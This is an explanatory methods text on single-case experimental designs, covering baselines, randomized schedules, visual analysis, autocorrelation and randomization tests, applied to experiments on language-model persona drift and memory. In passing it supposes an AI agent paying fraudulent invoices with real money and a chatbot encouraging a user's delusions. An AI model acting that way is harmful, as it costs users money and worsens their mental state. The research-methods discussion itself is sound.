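Harris and colleagues argue that a student who can't add fractions will usually do as badly on the third test as on the fifth, and that school records often show this before the study begins. Repeated failure can bore or discourage the student, and if scores fall during the baseline, the teaching that follows will look more effective than it was. For dangerous behavior such as biting, a long baseline is unethical. Harris and colleagues would give full credit for three or four stable points if the researcher also has a reason to stop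 there, such as earlier evidence that performance is low and steady. They add that some journals treat the minimum as a condition of publication and reject otherwise sound studies.

According to the CEC Division for Research's summary, the reason for keeping the minimum is that five points help readers see the trend and variability in a phase. Three points can easily suggest a false trend or hide a real one. Three different scores in random order form a steady rise or fall in 2 of the 6 possible orders, or one time in three. With five scores the chance is 1 in 60, and with six it is 1 in 360.

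As a compromise, Version 5.0 raised the minimum for the first baseline to six data points but accepted three if they were identical. This exception covers a student who scores 0 all three times, but not one who scores 0, 1 and 0.

The objection is weak for most model studies. A tutor doesn't get discouraged, probes on discarded forks leave the original conversation unchanged, and a longer baseline mainly costs money. But when waiting could hurt someone, such as when an agent is paying fraudulent invoices with real money or a chatbot is encouraging a user's delusions, the researcher should stop the harm and accept weaker evidence.

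### Waiting for stability or drawing the date at random

Researchers also disagree about how to decide when the baseline should end. Many behavior analysts use response-guided experimentation, in which they watch the data and change the condition once the baseline has settled, as Sidman advised. A stable baseline supports a clear prediction, while a change date chosen in advance may fall in the middle of a steep trend and waste the case. Ledford, in *No Randomization? No Problem*, argues that a carefully planned order of conditions can rule out other explanations without random assignment. Sometimes the treatment itself requires waiting. *Power of a randomization test in a single case multiple baseline AB* gives the example of an intervention that has to start just after the baseline becomes stable.

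A baseline can look stable by chance. Suppose a researcher hopes a reminder will raise the tutor's formality, and keeps extending the baseline until the scores are flat or falling. Sometimes the scores will be falling only because of a chance run of low ones, and when the run ends, they will rise even if the reminder does nothing. In *The impact of response-guided designs on count outcomes in single-case experimental design*, Swan, Pustejovsky and Beretvas (2020) warn that many stability rules also select baselines with unusually little variation, which can distort later estimates of the effect.

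Choosing at random when the treatment starts takes that decision away from the researcher. In the procedure Michiels and Onghena (2018) describe in *Randomized single-case AB phase designs*, the researcher fixes the total number of measurements and the minimum for each phase, lists every possible starting point for the treatment, and draws one at random. They argue that this makes even an AB design a valid experiment when nothing better is feasible, but they found that it could reliably detect only large effects, and only with many measurements.

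Levin and Kratochwill (2026), in *Single-Case Intervention Research in the Health Sciences*, summarize the case for randomization as "Randomization + Replication = Respectability (Almost)". Randomization protects the comparison within a study, and replication shows whether the effect occurs again, in the same case or in others. They write "almost" because a researcher also has to deal with problems that come up during the study, follow the published standards, and measure the right thing, since a random schedule doesn't correct a formality score that actually measures reply length.

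In *A systematic literature review of randomization procedures within single-case research designs*, Kittelman, Mowery and colleagues (2025) reviewed 717 reports in education from 2010 to 2022. They found a steady increase in randomization, but only 8% of the studies used a randomization test.

#### What waiting gains

Lanovaz and Primiani (2022), in *Waiting for baseline stability in single-case designs*, tested the traditional advice with simulated data. They generated 160,000 series that began with an unstable trend and turned each into three AB graphs. The first graph had a fixed baseline of three or five points. In the second, the baseline continued until the trend flattened. In the third, its length was random, but drawn from the same set of lengths as the second. They then applied a rule that counts how many treatment points lie above lines projected from the baseline:

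| Baseline | False alarms | Real effects detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and short | 4.5% | 49% |
| Extended until stable | 5.1% | 68% |
| Random length | 4.6% | 64% |

Waiting helped a lot compared with a short baseline, but baselines of random length gave most of the same gain. In a second experiment, which waited for the scatter to shrink instead, random lengths revealed slightly more real effects than waiting did (69% against 68%). Most of the benefit therefore came from collecting more baseline points. With a machine-learning classifier in place of the rule, the three kinds of baseline performed about equally well. The simulation covered only AB graphs and no human readers, so these results may not apply to ABAB experiments that people judge by eye.

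#### Randomizing after stability

A researcher can combine the two approaches by waiting until the baseline meets a written stability rule and then picking the starting point at random from the next few blocks. For the tutor, the rule might be that the last five counts differ by no more than three. Once the counts meet that rule, software picks one of the next four blocks at random. The researcher gets a stable baseline but can't choose the exact moment of the change. The significance test has to account for this procedure, and *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* notes that the usual logic may need adapting.

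Lanovaz and Primiani describe another version, called masked visual analysis, for multiple-baseline designs. When every tier looks stable, the researcher starts the treatment in a randomly chosen one without telling the analysts which. Once the analysts conclude that the treatment has started somewhere, the researcher moves on to the next tier. At the end, the analysts state the order in which the tiers were treated. Guessing would produce the correct order one time in six with three agents, which is too often to be convincing, and one time in 24 with four.

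Some researchers randomize when treatment starts, within limits, and don't wait for a stable baseline. Zhu and colleagues, who coached the mothers of autistic children, randomly chose each family's starting point from two sessions: the sixth or seventh baseline session for the first family in a group, the eighth or ninth for the second, and the tenth or eleventh for the third. *Blended cognitive behaviour therapy for children and adolescents with mitochondrial disease*, a trial protocol, randomly assigns patients to baselines of five to nine weeks. Its researchers decided not to check for stability before treatment because extending an unstable baseline would undo the randomization.

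For model studies, randomizing the schedule in advance is usually better, because the researcher can first run a few trial conversations, see how long the persona takes to settle, and set the minimum baseline accordingly. Clinicians can't run trials on copies of a patient, so they have a stronger reason to watch the baseline as it develops. Randomizing after the baseline stabilizes suits a continuing agent whose history makes trial runs a poor guide.

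### SCRIBE and RoBiNT

*Randomization and Data-Analysis Items in Quality Standards for Single-Case Experimental Studies* compares 11 sets of standards for these experiments. Groups led by the psychologist Robyn Tate developed two of the most useful alternatives to the WWC standards.

SCRIBE 2016, the Single-Case Reporting Guideline in Behavioral Interventions, is a list of 26 items that a published report should contain. These include the design, any changes to the plan, the randomization method, who knew which condition was in effect, how faithfully the researcher delivered the treatment, and the results for each case. A poor experiment can satisfy SCRIBE if the report describes it fully, but readers can then see its flaws.

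Full reporting can also help a good study. *Reducing aggressive behavior in forensic inpatients with virtual reality aggression prevention training* (2026), which follows SCRIBE, describes its design as nonconcurrent. The WWC gives nonconcurrent designs its lowest rating. But the paper also reports that all ten participants entered the baseline at the same time, so a reader can question the label.

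RoBiNT, the Risk of Bias in N-of-1 Trials scale, scores how well researchers designed and carried out a study. It has 15 items worth up to two points each. Seven concern internal validity, or whether the treatment caused the change. These cover the design, randomization, number of measurements, masking of the people taking part, masking of the scorers, scorer agreement, and delivery of the treatment. The other eight include the description of the case and setting, the raw data, the analysis, and replication. Unlike the WWC, RoBiNT gives credit for randomization and masking, so two studies with the same WWC rating can get quite different RoBiNT scores.

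### A checklist for model studies

No such standard exists yet for language models, so the following list is a proposal. The first nine rows adapt WWC requirements, and the last four address problems especially common with models.

| Requirement | What it means in a model study |
|---|---|
| Researcher control | Software changes the condition on schedule; neither the user nor the model decides |
| Scorer agreement | People check at least 20% of the judge model's scores, with some from every phase, and report kappa |
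| Consistent measurement | Probe wordings, sampling settings and judge version stay the same |
| A fair outcome measure | The treatment text does not supply the answers to the probes |
| No confounding factor | Topic, tools and simulated user stay the same, and neutral text replaces the treatment in baseline phases |
| Three attempts | The condition changes three times in one conversation, or once in each of three separate agents at different times |
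| Enough points | The first baseline has six blocks and each later phase has five; repeated replies at one moment count as one point |
| No leftover effects | The researcher restores the memory between sessions or measures carryover on forks |
| Raw data | The report includes every reply and score |
| Version pinning | The researcher fixes the model version and tests a fresh copy in every block |
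| Preregistered switching | The researcher files the schedule, or the rule for drawing it, before the first block |
| Complete logs | The log contains the exact context at every measurement |
| Every case started | The report includes conversations that failed, stopped early or showed no effect |

The rule about a fair outcome measure comes from the WWC's ban on "overaligned" measures, which contain material that the researcher supplied in only one condition. Ding and colleagues' anchor created this problem by giving away the answers to the persona probes. The WWC makes an exception for skills that must be taught directly, such as getting dressed. Researchers could likewise test whether a model follows an instruction, as long as they don't claim to have restored the whole persona.

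Version pinning means using a model version that should not change during the experiment. The safest way is to run an open model from a saved copy of its weights. On a hosted service, the researcher can choose a version with a fixed date in its name. However, one such version of GPT-4o changed suddenly, as described earlier, so the name alone is not enough, and the list also includes the fresh copy.

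Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should name the switching rule, the main outcome and the analysis. *A Priori Justification for Effect Measures in Single-Case Experimental Design* argues for also justifying the effect measure in advance.

Reporting every case matters more with models because researchers can so easily run many conversations. Suppose a reminder does nothing, but each ABAB conversation has a 5% chance of appearing to show an effect. Among 20 independent conversations, the chance that at least one appears to show an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Publishing only that one would make a useless reminder look effective. The 2010 WWC panel asked reviewers to track cases that dropped out and record why. For models, the reasons might include a crash, a refusal or a full context window. The researcher should also report the phase in which each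 happened, because if the tutor refuses to continue only when it receives the reminder, the refusals are a result too.

### Grading an anecdote and an ABAB experiment

A user's story that their chatbot was fine until they switched on its memory feature can be compared with the ABAB experiment on the formal tutor. Suppose the researcher filed a plan for 24 blocks, with at least 6, 5, 5 and 5 blocks in the four phases. That leaves three spare blocks, which can be divided among the phases in 20 ways. Software picked one at random, giving phases of 6, 5, 7 and 6 blocks. A judge model scored all 240 answers without seeing the condition, and two people checked 60 of them, drawn from every phase. The researcher had also started a second conversation, which stopped in block 9 when the provider's service failed.

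| Requirement | Memory anecdote | Tutor experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher control | No; the user may have changed the setting because of an odd reply | Yes; software followed the schedule |
| Scorer agreement | None | Yes, if the people and the judge reach a kappa of 0.60 |
| Consistent measurement | No; "fine" and "weird" have no definition | Yes; the probes and judge stayed the same |
| A fair outcome measure | There is no measure | Yes, if the reminder describes the role without answering the probes |
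| No confounding factor | Unknown; the topic may have changed too | Yes, with similar topics and neutral text in baseline phases |
| Three attempts | One | Three |
| Enough points | Unknown | Yes |
| No leftover effects | Unknown; the new setting may have saved notes | Forks without the reminder show how much carryover there was |
| Raw data | Perhaps a few screenshots | Yes |
| Version pinning | No | Yes, with a fresh copy as a check |
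| Preregistered switching | No | Yes |
| Complete logs | No; the user can't see the full context | Yes |
| Every case started | No; users who noticed nothing didn't post | Yes, including the conversation that failed |

The anecdote fails the standards because the condition changed only once, and a more detailed account from the user wouldn't fix that. It is still a good reason to run the 12 pairs of sessions described earlier. The tutor experiment would earn the top rating for its design, but one completed conversation is too few cases to calculate the WWC's effect size. The researcher has to assess the effect from the graph and a test suited to a single series.

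## Visual analysis and how far it can be trusted

In visual analysis, a researcher plots every measurement on a line graph, marks where the condition changed, and judges by eye whether the behavior changed with it. Behavior analysts have long preferred this method, though the What Works Clearinghouse now calculates effect sizes instead. *Systematic Use of Visual Analysis for Assessing Outcomes in Single Case Design* (Ledford, Lane and Severini, 2017) lists six features to check: level, trend, variability, immediacy, overlap and consistency.

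### Reading the tutor's graph

The healthcare study *Strategies to reduce low-value care* sets out a standard order of reading. The analyst first checks that the baseline is predictable, then looks for a pattern within each phase, then compares neighboring phases, and finally considers all the phases together. The formal tutor's ABAB experiment, which counted out-of-persona answers in 24 blocks, gives these results within phases:

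| Phase | Reminder | Median count | Trend per block | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | No | 6.5 | +0.26 | 5–8 |
| B1 | Yes | 3 | −0.30 | 2–5 |
| A2 | No | 6 | +0.32 | 5–8 |
| B2 | Yes | 3 | −0.14 | 2–4 |

The median is a safer summary of level than the mean here, because one unusual block can greatly shift the mean of a short phase. All four trends are small.

Variability is harder to judge. Ledford and colleagues describe a common rule, which counts a phase as stable if at least 80% of its points lie within 25% of the median. By that rule both B phases are unstable, because 25% of a median of 3 is less than one answer, yet B2 has the narrowest range of the four phases. If the researcher had instead counted the answers that stayed in persona, both B phases would pass and A1 would fail. The rule works badly for small counts, and the range is more useful.

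The analyst then compares each phase with the one before it. *A tutorial for software options to aid in assessing functional relations* (Manolov, 2026) assesses immediacy by comparing the last three points of one phase with the first three of the next. Overlap is the number of points in the new phase that fall within the range of the previous phase.

| Change | Mean of last three, then first three | Overlapping points |
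|---|---|---|
| A1 to B1 | 7.0, then 4.0 | 1 of 5 |
| B1 to A2 | 3.3, then 6.0 | 1 of 7 |
| A2 to B2 | 7.0, then 3.0 | 0 of 6 |

Consistency means that phases under the same condition look alike and that each change of condition has a similar effect. Ledford and colleagues consider it the most important feature, and prefer small effects that recur to large ones that don't. The tutor's phase means moved by three or more answers each time, in the expected direction and almost at once. Most analysts would conclude that there is a functional relation.

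Manolov adds that researchers should decide before collecting data which feature they expect to change, which for the reminder is level. Otherwise, an analyst who finds no drop in level could call a slight change in slope the effect.

### Why behavior analysts defend it

A graph shows the whole record, including a rising baseline, an outlier or an effect that appears three blocks late. An effect size usually measures one feature and can hide the rest. Ledford and colleagues argue that effect sizes help researchers judge how much a behavior changed, but not whether the condition caused the change.

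Visual analysis can also guide decisions during the experiment, which a statistical test run only after the last block cannot. A researcher who plots each block as it arrives can extend an unstable baseline, or notice that an untreated agent has changed and check whether the treatment leaked to it.

Defenders of visual analysis also see its tendency to miss small effects as an advantage. *Telehealth Rehabilitation for Cognitive Impairment* says that visual inspection is reliable when results are strong, and so encourages researchers to look for powerful treatments. The protocol for *T-ScEmo4ALL Plus+*, a treatment for social difficulties after brain injury, starts with visual analysis on the assumption that a difference nobody can see is unlikely to matter to a patient.

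That assumption suits the tutor, whose first drop was about three times the standard deviation of its baseline, but it suits the memory experiment less well. Retrieval added only about one wrong answer in ten, and 7 of the 12 sessions with retrieval had scores within the range of the sessions without it. An analyst might reasonably see no clear effect on that graph, but a company with millions of users would still want to know about an increase of that size.

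### Agreement and accuracy

Trained people often reach different verdicts about the same graph, which limits how far visual analysis can be trusted. *Interrater agreement of visual analysis in single-subject decisions* (Ottenbacher) combined 14 studies with 789 raters and found an agreement of 0.58, with no difference by experience. Two analysts choosing at random between two verdicts would agree half the time. *Interrater agreement between visual analysts of single-case data* (Ninci, Vannest and colleagues, 2015) combined 32 results from 19 articles and found a higher agreement of 0.76, which is still below the 80% that the What Works Clearinghouse requires of people who score behavior.

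Analysts can also agree on a wrong answer. Researchers measure accuracy with simulated graphs because they know whether each one contains a real effect. In *Machine learning to analyze single-case graphs*, Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021) gave 1,024 simulated AB graphs to five behavior analysts who had doctoral-level certification and taught the subject. Pairs of analysts agreed on 75% of graphs on average, and individual analysts were right on 63% to 74%.

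Those accuracy figures are worse than they look, because 640 of the graphs contained an effect and someone who answered "effect" every time would have been right on 62.5% of all the graphs. The analysts did have useful skill, but they traded missed effects against false alarms. The one who detected the most real effects also saw an effect in more than 40% of the graphs that had none, while the one with the fewest false alarms missed the most real effects.

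The test was hard because baselines had only three or five points, many effects were small, and the analysts had to imagine how the rest of an experiment would have gone. But experts have also done poorly with more complex graphs. *Generalized Linear Mixed Effects Modeling (GLMM) of Functional Analysis Graphical Construction Elements* reports that Rader and colleagues tested 121 doctoral-level analysts on graphs used to identify what maintains a problem behavior. Accuracy was 63% after 13 outliers were excluded. The analysts tended to miss conditions that were only slightly above the control.

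#### False alarms from autocorrelation

Autocorrelation can make a graph look like convincing evidence of an effect when there is none. Suppose the tutor happens to answer formally in block 7 and then imitates that reply for the next few blocks. If the reminder also began in block 7, the graph will show a drop that starts with the reminder and lasts.

Matyas and Greenwood (1990), in *Visual analysis of single-case time series*, tested visual analysis by giving 37 postgraduate students graphs that varied in effect size, scatter and autocorrelation (0, 0.3 or 0.6). The students saw effects in 16% to 84% of the cases where there was none, and missed 0% to 22% of real ones. False alarms rose with both autocorrelation and scatter. Behavior analysts had often assumed that visual analysis was conservative, but these results suggested that it was not.

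The 84% is probably too high. Each combination of settings had only one graph, so one unusual graph could inflate that combination's rate, and the formula used to generate the autocorrelated graphs created differences between phases even without a treatment. When other researchers corrected both problems, raising the autocorrelation from 0 to 0.3 still increased false alarms from 33% to 49% among adults recruited online. Graduate students, mostly from behavior analysis programs, did about as badly.

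Lanovaz and Hranchuk found no significant increase in false alarms with an autocorrelation of 0.2, a typical value for published single-case graphs. An existing trend was a bigger problem and increased false alarms for all five analysts. The risk from autocorrelation therefore depends on its strength, which could easily exceed 0.2 in a chat where the model's earlier replies are part of its input.

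Sampling more replies per point can make this worse. Suppose the variances are 4 among replies and 1 over time, as in the earlier invented example, and the tutor's true level has an autocorrelation of 0.6 from one point to the next. With one reply per point, noise reduces the autocorrelation of the plotted scores to 0.6 × 1/5 = 0.12. With 16 replies per point, it is 0.6 × 1/1.25 = 0.48. The scores averaged over 16 replies are more accurate and look smoother on a graph, but their slow fluctuations are easier to mistake for effects.

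#### How much replication helps

Most of these tests used AB graphs, which behavior analysts don't accept as proof of an effect anyway. Suppose an analyst wrongly sees a change in 10% of single comparisons and detects 80% of real ones, and that the errors are independent. With three comparisons, the results depend on how many the analyst requires:

| Rule | False alarms | Real effects detected |
|---|---|---|
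| One comparison only | 10% | 80% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% |

*How Many Tiers Do We Need?* found a similar pattern when two doctoral-level analysts judged 900 tiers from 300 simulated multiple-baseline graphs. Requiring a clear change in at least two of three tiers kept false alarms below 5% and detected more than 80% of real effects. Requiring a change in all three missed too many real effects. Replication therefore protects against errors better than expertise does, provided the errors are independent across tiers. They may not be if the judge model becomes more lenient halfway through, since that can distort every tier at once.

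### The shape of the graph

The same numbers can look like a large or a small effect depending on the axes. Dart and Radley (2017), in *The Impact of Ordinate Scaling On the Visual Analysis of Single-Case Data*, showed 32 raters eight ABAB data sets, each drawn with four different vertical scales. When the scale covered a narrower range, raters were less accurate and more likely to overestimate the effect. The tutor's axis should therefore run from 0 to 10, the full range for a block of ten probes. An average persona drift of 0.165 on a 3-point scale would look large on an axis that stopped at 0.2.

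Width matters too. Radley, Dart and Wright (2018), in *The Effect of Data Points Per X- To Y-Axis Ratio*, had 29 experienced raters judge 40 multiple-baseline graphs with different proportions. Kubina, Kostewicz and colleagues (2023) explain how to calculate the ratio they used:

ratio = (length of horizontal axis / length of vertical axis) / number of points the horizontal axis can hold.

Raters judged effects as larger when the ratio was lower, which happens when a graph fits many points into a narrow space. Radley and colleagues recommend a ratio of at least 0.14. If the tutor's graph is 12 centimeters wide and 6 centimeters high, its ratio is 2/24, or about 0.08. To reach 0.14 at the same height, it would have to be about 20 centimeters wide. Researchers can choose the axes in advance and use the same ones for every case, which also prevents them from trying several versions and publishing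 the most impressive one.

### Fixed questions and projected lines

One remedy is to have analysts answer the same questions in the same order. Ledford and colleagues provide a worksheet of yes-or-no questions about the six features. The analyst then decides whether there is a functional relation, rates their confidence from 1 to 4 and estimates the size of the effect. Other protocols convert the answers to a numerical score. If two analysts disagree, comparing their worksheets can show whether they disagreed about the trend or the overlap. Both could still be wrong, and Lanovaz and Hranchuk call for tests of whether such protocols improve accuracy.

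The dual-criterion method, which Fisher, Kelley and Lomas introduced in 2003, replaces part of the judgment with a count. The researcher extends the baseline's mean line and trend line into the treatment phase and counts the treatment points that lie beyond both lines in the expected direction. The conservative version first moves both lines a quarter of a standard deviation toward the expected effect, which makes them harder to pass.

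*Conservative Dual-Criterion Method for Single-Case Research* (Swoboda, Kratochwill and Levin, 2010) lists how many points have to pass: 5 of 5, 6 of 6 or 7, 7 of 8, and 8 of 9 or 10. It treats each change of condition in an ABAB experiment as a separate comparison.

The tutor's first baseline has a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.05, a quarter of which is 0.26. The reminder should lower the counts, so the level line moves down to 6.24. The trend line, which rises by 0.26 per block, would reach 7.40 in block 7 and moves down to 7.14. All five counts in B1 lie below both lines. The other two comparisons work the same way, except that the lines move up when the researcher expects a rise:

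| Comparison | Level line | Trend line at the first new block | Points beyond both lines | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to B1 | 6.24 | 7.14 | 5 of 5 | 5 |
| B1 to A2 | 3.69 | 2.79 | 7 of 7 | 6 |
| A2 to B2 | 6.18 | 7.47 | 6 of 6 | 6 |

The trend line matters more when the baseline is already moving in the expected direction. In the earlier example, formality fell steadily from 10 to 6 before the slang and from 5 to 1 after it. All five later scores are below the level line but about 0.4 above the adjusted trend line. Because none of them is below both lines, the method correctly gives no evidence of an effect.

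The thresholds are based on treating each point as a coin toss. Swoboda and colleagues warn that this is wrong because neighboring points are not independent when the data are autocorrelated, and because the chance that a point passes two lines is not one half. They also describe the extension to ABAB designs as informal and in need of testing. Even a perfect score shows only that the counts changed, and the design has to rule out other causes.

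In Lanovaz and Hranchuk's test, the conservative method was right on 73% of graphs, about as often as the best analysts. Its advantage is that every researcher who uses it gets the same answer. A machine-learning classifier did better, at 81%, but Lanovaz and Hranchuk had trained it on 96,000 graphs from the same kind of simulation as the test, so it might do worse on real data.

### Hiding the schedule from the analyst

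An analyst who knows when the reminder began will look for a change at that point. Masked visual analysis, introduced earlier as a way to start treatments at random, hides the starting point from the analyst. *Masked Visual Analysis* (Byun, Hitchcock and Ferron, 2017) used it in a multiple-baseline study of people who had trouble pronouncing "r" sounds. A researcher who didn't know the participants' identities or treatment assignments made the phase decisions, so those decisions could still depend on the data.

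The tutor experiment could use a version of this. Its software had drawn one of 20 possible schedules, so the steps would be:

1. A colleague removes the phase labels and gives the analyst the 24 counts with the list of 20 schedules.
2. The analyst chooses the schedule that fits best and writes it down.
3. The colleague reveals the real one.

If the reminder did nothing, the analyst would have a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of choosing correctly. Lanovaz and Primiani say the chance should be below 5%, so even a correct answer would just miss their standard. Adding one more block, with the same minimum phase lengths, would give 35 possible schedules and lower the chance to 2.9%.

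This test can be demanding. In the tutor's counts, the drops at blocks 7 and 19 are easy to find, but the return to baseline is not. Block 12 has a count of 5, which also occurs in B1, so A2 could reasonably start at block 12 or 13. Accepting both answers would double the chance of a lucky guess to 10%. A researcher who expects slow changes should therefore allow only starting points several blocks apart, which requires a longer experiment.

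In computer simulations of multiple-baseline experiments with four cases, masked analysis kept false detections below 5% and often found more than 80% of real effects. It worked better when the analyst could extend phases while watching the data than when phases had fixed lengths. Masking doesn't make up for an analyst's lack of skill, but it requires the analyst to find the change instead of just confirming it.

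### Models as graph readers

AI researchers may want a model to do the visual analysis, especially if they have thousands of conversations to analyze. *AI-Based Evaluation of Intervention Effects in Single-Case Designs* (2026) tested Claude on 80 simulated AB graphs. Claude detected 93% of real effects but also reported an effect in 33% of the graphs that had none, which is a reason for caution. These rates resemble those of the most generous of Lanovaz and Hranchuk's five analysts, although the graphs were different.

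That error rate is less tolerable when real effects are rare. Suppose a model with those error rates screens graphs from 100 conversations, ten of which contain a real effect. It would flag about nine of the ten and about 30 of the other 90, so roughly three quarters of the flagged graphs would be false alarms. If each graph instead showed an ABAB experiment and the model had to detect all three changes, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.33³, or 3.6%, while the model would still detect 80% of real effects. This again assumes independent errors, but a trend that runs through a whole conversation could cause more than one error.

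The errors can also compound when one model produces the replies, a second scores them and a third reads the graph. If the second model gradually becomes stricter, the third receives a smooth trend and cannot trace it to the scoring. Scoring all the replies at the end with one fixed judge, as recommended earlier, prevents this. It is also safer to have ordinary software draw the lines and count the points, since it does this the same way every time.

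Lanovaz and Hranchuk suggest training human analysts on simulated graphs with known answers until their error rates are acceptably low. Researchers can test a model in the same way on many more graphs. They should simulate graphs with the phase lengths, scatter and autocorrelation they expect in their experiment, include many with no effect, and report the false-positive and false-negative rates for the exact model and prompt they use. They should also show the model some graphs more than once with different axes, to see whether its answer changes.

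Models are well suited to masked analysis because a new chat without stored memory contains only what the researcher puts in it. The researcher can supply the counts and the list of possible schedules while leaving out the hypothesis, the phase labels and the original conversation. Masking is harder with a human colleague, who may already have heard about the experiment.

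## Statistical analysis: randomization tests, effect sizes and models of change

The effect of retrieval in the memory experiment was hard to judge by eye. A statistical test can show how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The most familiar test, the t-test, is usually a poor choice for a single case.

### Why an ordinary t-test fails

A t-test divides the difference between two averages by the amount that difference would typically vary by chance. This calculation assumes that the measurements are independent. But if the tutor imitates its own earlier replies, block 8 partly repeats block 7, and the data contain less information than the same number of independent blocks would.

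The usual measure of this is the lag-one autocorrelation, r, which is the correlation between each measurement and the next. Suppose the correlation shrinks to r², r³ and so on for measurements further apart. The formulas that Tang, Landes and Hutson (2020), in *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation*, derive for this case then simplify to an effective number of observations:

m′ = m²(1 − r)² / (m − 2r − mr² + 2rᵐ⁺¹),

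where m is the actual number. For a long series, this is close to m(1 − r)/(1 + r). With an autocorrelation of 0.5, 12 measurements are worth only 4.5 independent ones.

Suppose the tutor's formality averages 7 over 12 blocks and 6 over the next 12, with a standard deviation of 1 in each phase. An ordinary t-test gives t = 2.45 with 22 degrees of freedom, and p is about .02. If the autocorrelation is 0.5, the corrected test gives t = 1.38 with 7 degrees of freedom, and p is about .21, so the difference is quite compatible with chance.

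Correcting for autocorrelation can change decisions. Tang and colleagues reanalyzed single-patient trials of amitriptyline for fibromyalgia. For one patient, whose estimated autocorrelation was 0.41, the correction raised p from .04 to .15. They also reanalyzed tests of impulsivity in 119 people treated for opioid dependence. The original method, which assumed independence, had found a change in 69 people, while the corrected test for paired data found a change in 37.

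*N-of-1 trials in clinical research* cites a review in which 83.8% of publications on such trials ignored autocorrelation. When autocorrelation is positive, ordinary t-tests find more differences than corrected ones. The paper states the reverse, repeating an error in Tang and colleagues' discussion that their examples contradict.

#### How much autocorrelation to expect

Shadish and Sullivan (2011), in *Characteristics of single-case designs used to assess intervention effects in 2008*, examined 809 data series from 113 studies. After a correction for short series, the average autocorrelation was 0.20 overall, 0.19 for reversal designs, 0.32 for multiple-baseline designs and about zero for alternating treatments. Barnard-Brak, Watkins and Richman (2021), in *Autocorrelation and estimates of treatment effect size for single-case experimental design data*, found a higher average of 0.46 in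 304 series. Part of the gap may arise because Shadish and Sullivan first removed trends and treatment effects, either of which makes neighboring points more alike if left in the data.

Autocorrelation varies even more in conversations with language models. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, calculated 66 measures for each turn in 202 conversations between people and chatbots. Average autocorrelation ranged from −0.39 to 0.92 across the measures. The highest values came from running totals, which change little from one turn to the next. Only four people took part, and one of them supplied 79% of the data, so these figures are a reason to check for autocorrelation rather than estimates of typical values.

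Autocorrelation is difficult to check in a short experiment. *Modeling Heterogeneity of the Level-1 Error Covariance Matrix in Multilevel Models* reports that the usual estimator needs over 100 observations for its bias to be negligible, but the median series in Shadish and Sullivan's survey had 20. Tang and colleagues' corrected tests therefore still gave too many false positives when series were short and autocorrelation was positive.

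Long phases are the most vulnerable because a slow fluctuation can fall almost entirely within one phase. *Disentangling personalized treatment effects from "time-of-the-day" confounding in mobile health studies* explains that autocorrelation does not distort a t-test when unpaired measurements come in nearly random order.

### Comparing the real schedule with the alternatives

A randomization test doesn't require an estimate of the autocorrelation. If the tutor's reminder has no effect, the 24 counts of out-of-persona answers, including any effects of imitation or slow drift, would have been the same whichever schedule the software had drawn. Only the assignment of the labels A and B to blocks would have differed.

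The researcher can therefore keep the counts in order, relabel them according to every possible schedule, and calculate the difference between the A and B averages each time. If the reminder did nothing and every schedule was equally likely, the real one had no special claim to a large difference. The p-value is

p = (schedules with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (all possible schedules).

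To count the schedules for an ABAB experiment, let N be the number of blocks and k the minimum in each phase. After each of the four phases gets its k blocks, N − 4k spare blocks remain. Imagine these in a row with three dividers among them, which split them into four groups, one for each phase. Every placement of the dividers gives a different schedule, so the number of schedules is the number of ways to choose three positions from N − 4k + 3:

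C(N − 4k + 3, 3).

*Type I error rates and power of two randomization test procedures* gives the general version for any number of phases. With at least five blocks per phase, the results are:

| Total blocks | Possible schedules | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | No test possible |
| 21 | 4 | .25 |
| 22 | 10 | .10 |
| 23 | 20 | .05 |
| 24 | 35 | .029 |
| 30 | 286 | .003 |

If every phase has exactly five blocks, only one schedule is possible, so a randomization test has no other schedules to compare it with. Adding four blocks and choosing their positions at random allows other schedules, which makes the test possible.

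In the tutor experiment, the average count was 6.46 without the reminder and 3.09 with it. The difference of 3.37 is the largest of the 35, so p is 1/35, or about .029. The second largest, 3.33, comes from starting the second baseline one block later.

That value holds only if the software drew the schedule from those 35 before the experiment. The plan described earlier, which required six blocks in the first baseline, allowed only 20 schedules, so its p-value is 1/20, or .05. The researcher can't switch to the list of 35 afterward because it includes schedules that could never have occurred. *Power of a randomization test* likewise requires that every combination of starting points listed for a multiple-baseline experiment was possible and equally likely.

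If the researcher chose the dates by watching the graph, this test has no valid list of possible dates. *The Permutation Distancing Test for dependent single-case observational AB-phase design data* proposes a different method for AB data without a random starting point, but no calculation can replace the protection a random schedule gives against a badly timed outside event.

#### Flipping the signs of 12 pairs

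In the memory experiment, the list contains the 4,096 orders that the coin flips could have produced. If retrieval has no effect, swapping the labels within a pair changes only the sign of that pair's difference.

The actual differences were 2, 1, 0, 3, 1, 2, −1, 2, 1, 0, 2 and 1, for a total of 14. If all the nonzero differences were positive, the total would be 16. To reach at least 14, at most one difference can be negative, and it must be one of the five of size 1. That gives six possible sets of signs. Each of the two zeros can have either label, so the six sets correspond to 6 × 4 = 24 coin sequences. The one-sided p-value is 24/4,096, or about .006.

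AI researchers already use a version of this test on groups of questions. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) compared a model's answers to prompts with and without language learners' mistakes, randomly swapping the two conditions within each item 10,000 times. Random sampling saves time when there are too many possible swaps to try them all.

### The smallest p-value for several agents

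The three invoice agents could have received the memory file in only six orders. The real order fits the data best, but p is still 1/6, or .17, the smallest value this design allows. With four agents, the minimum p would be 1/24, or .042. With three agents, the researcher could randomize the order and also draw each starting point at random from two possible blocks, which would give 6 × 2³ = 48 schedules and a minimum p of 1/48, or .021.

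In *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence*, Hanniffy and Kelly (2025) taught three care workers to give people with dementia only as much help as they needed with standing up, drinking and brushing their teeth. All three workers improved on all three tasks, and in seven of the nine comparisons every score after training was higher than every score before it. The researchers had randomized the order of the workers but not the exact starting points, and their software could not return a meaningful p-value. They reported effect sizes instead and recommended randomizing the starting points too.

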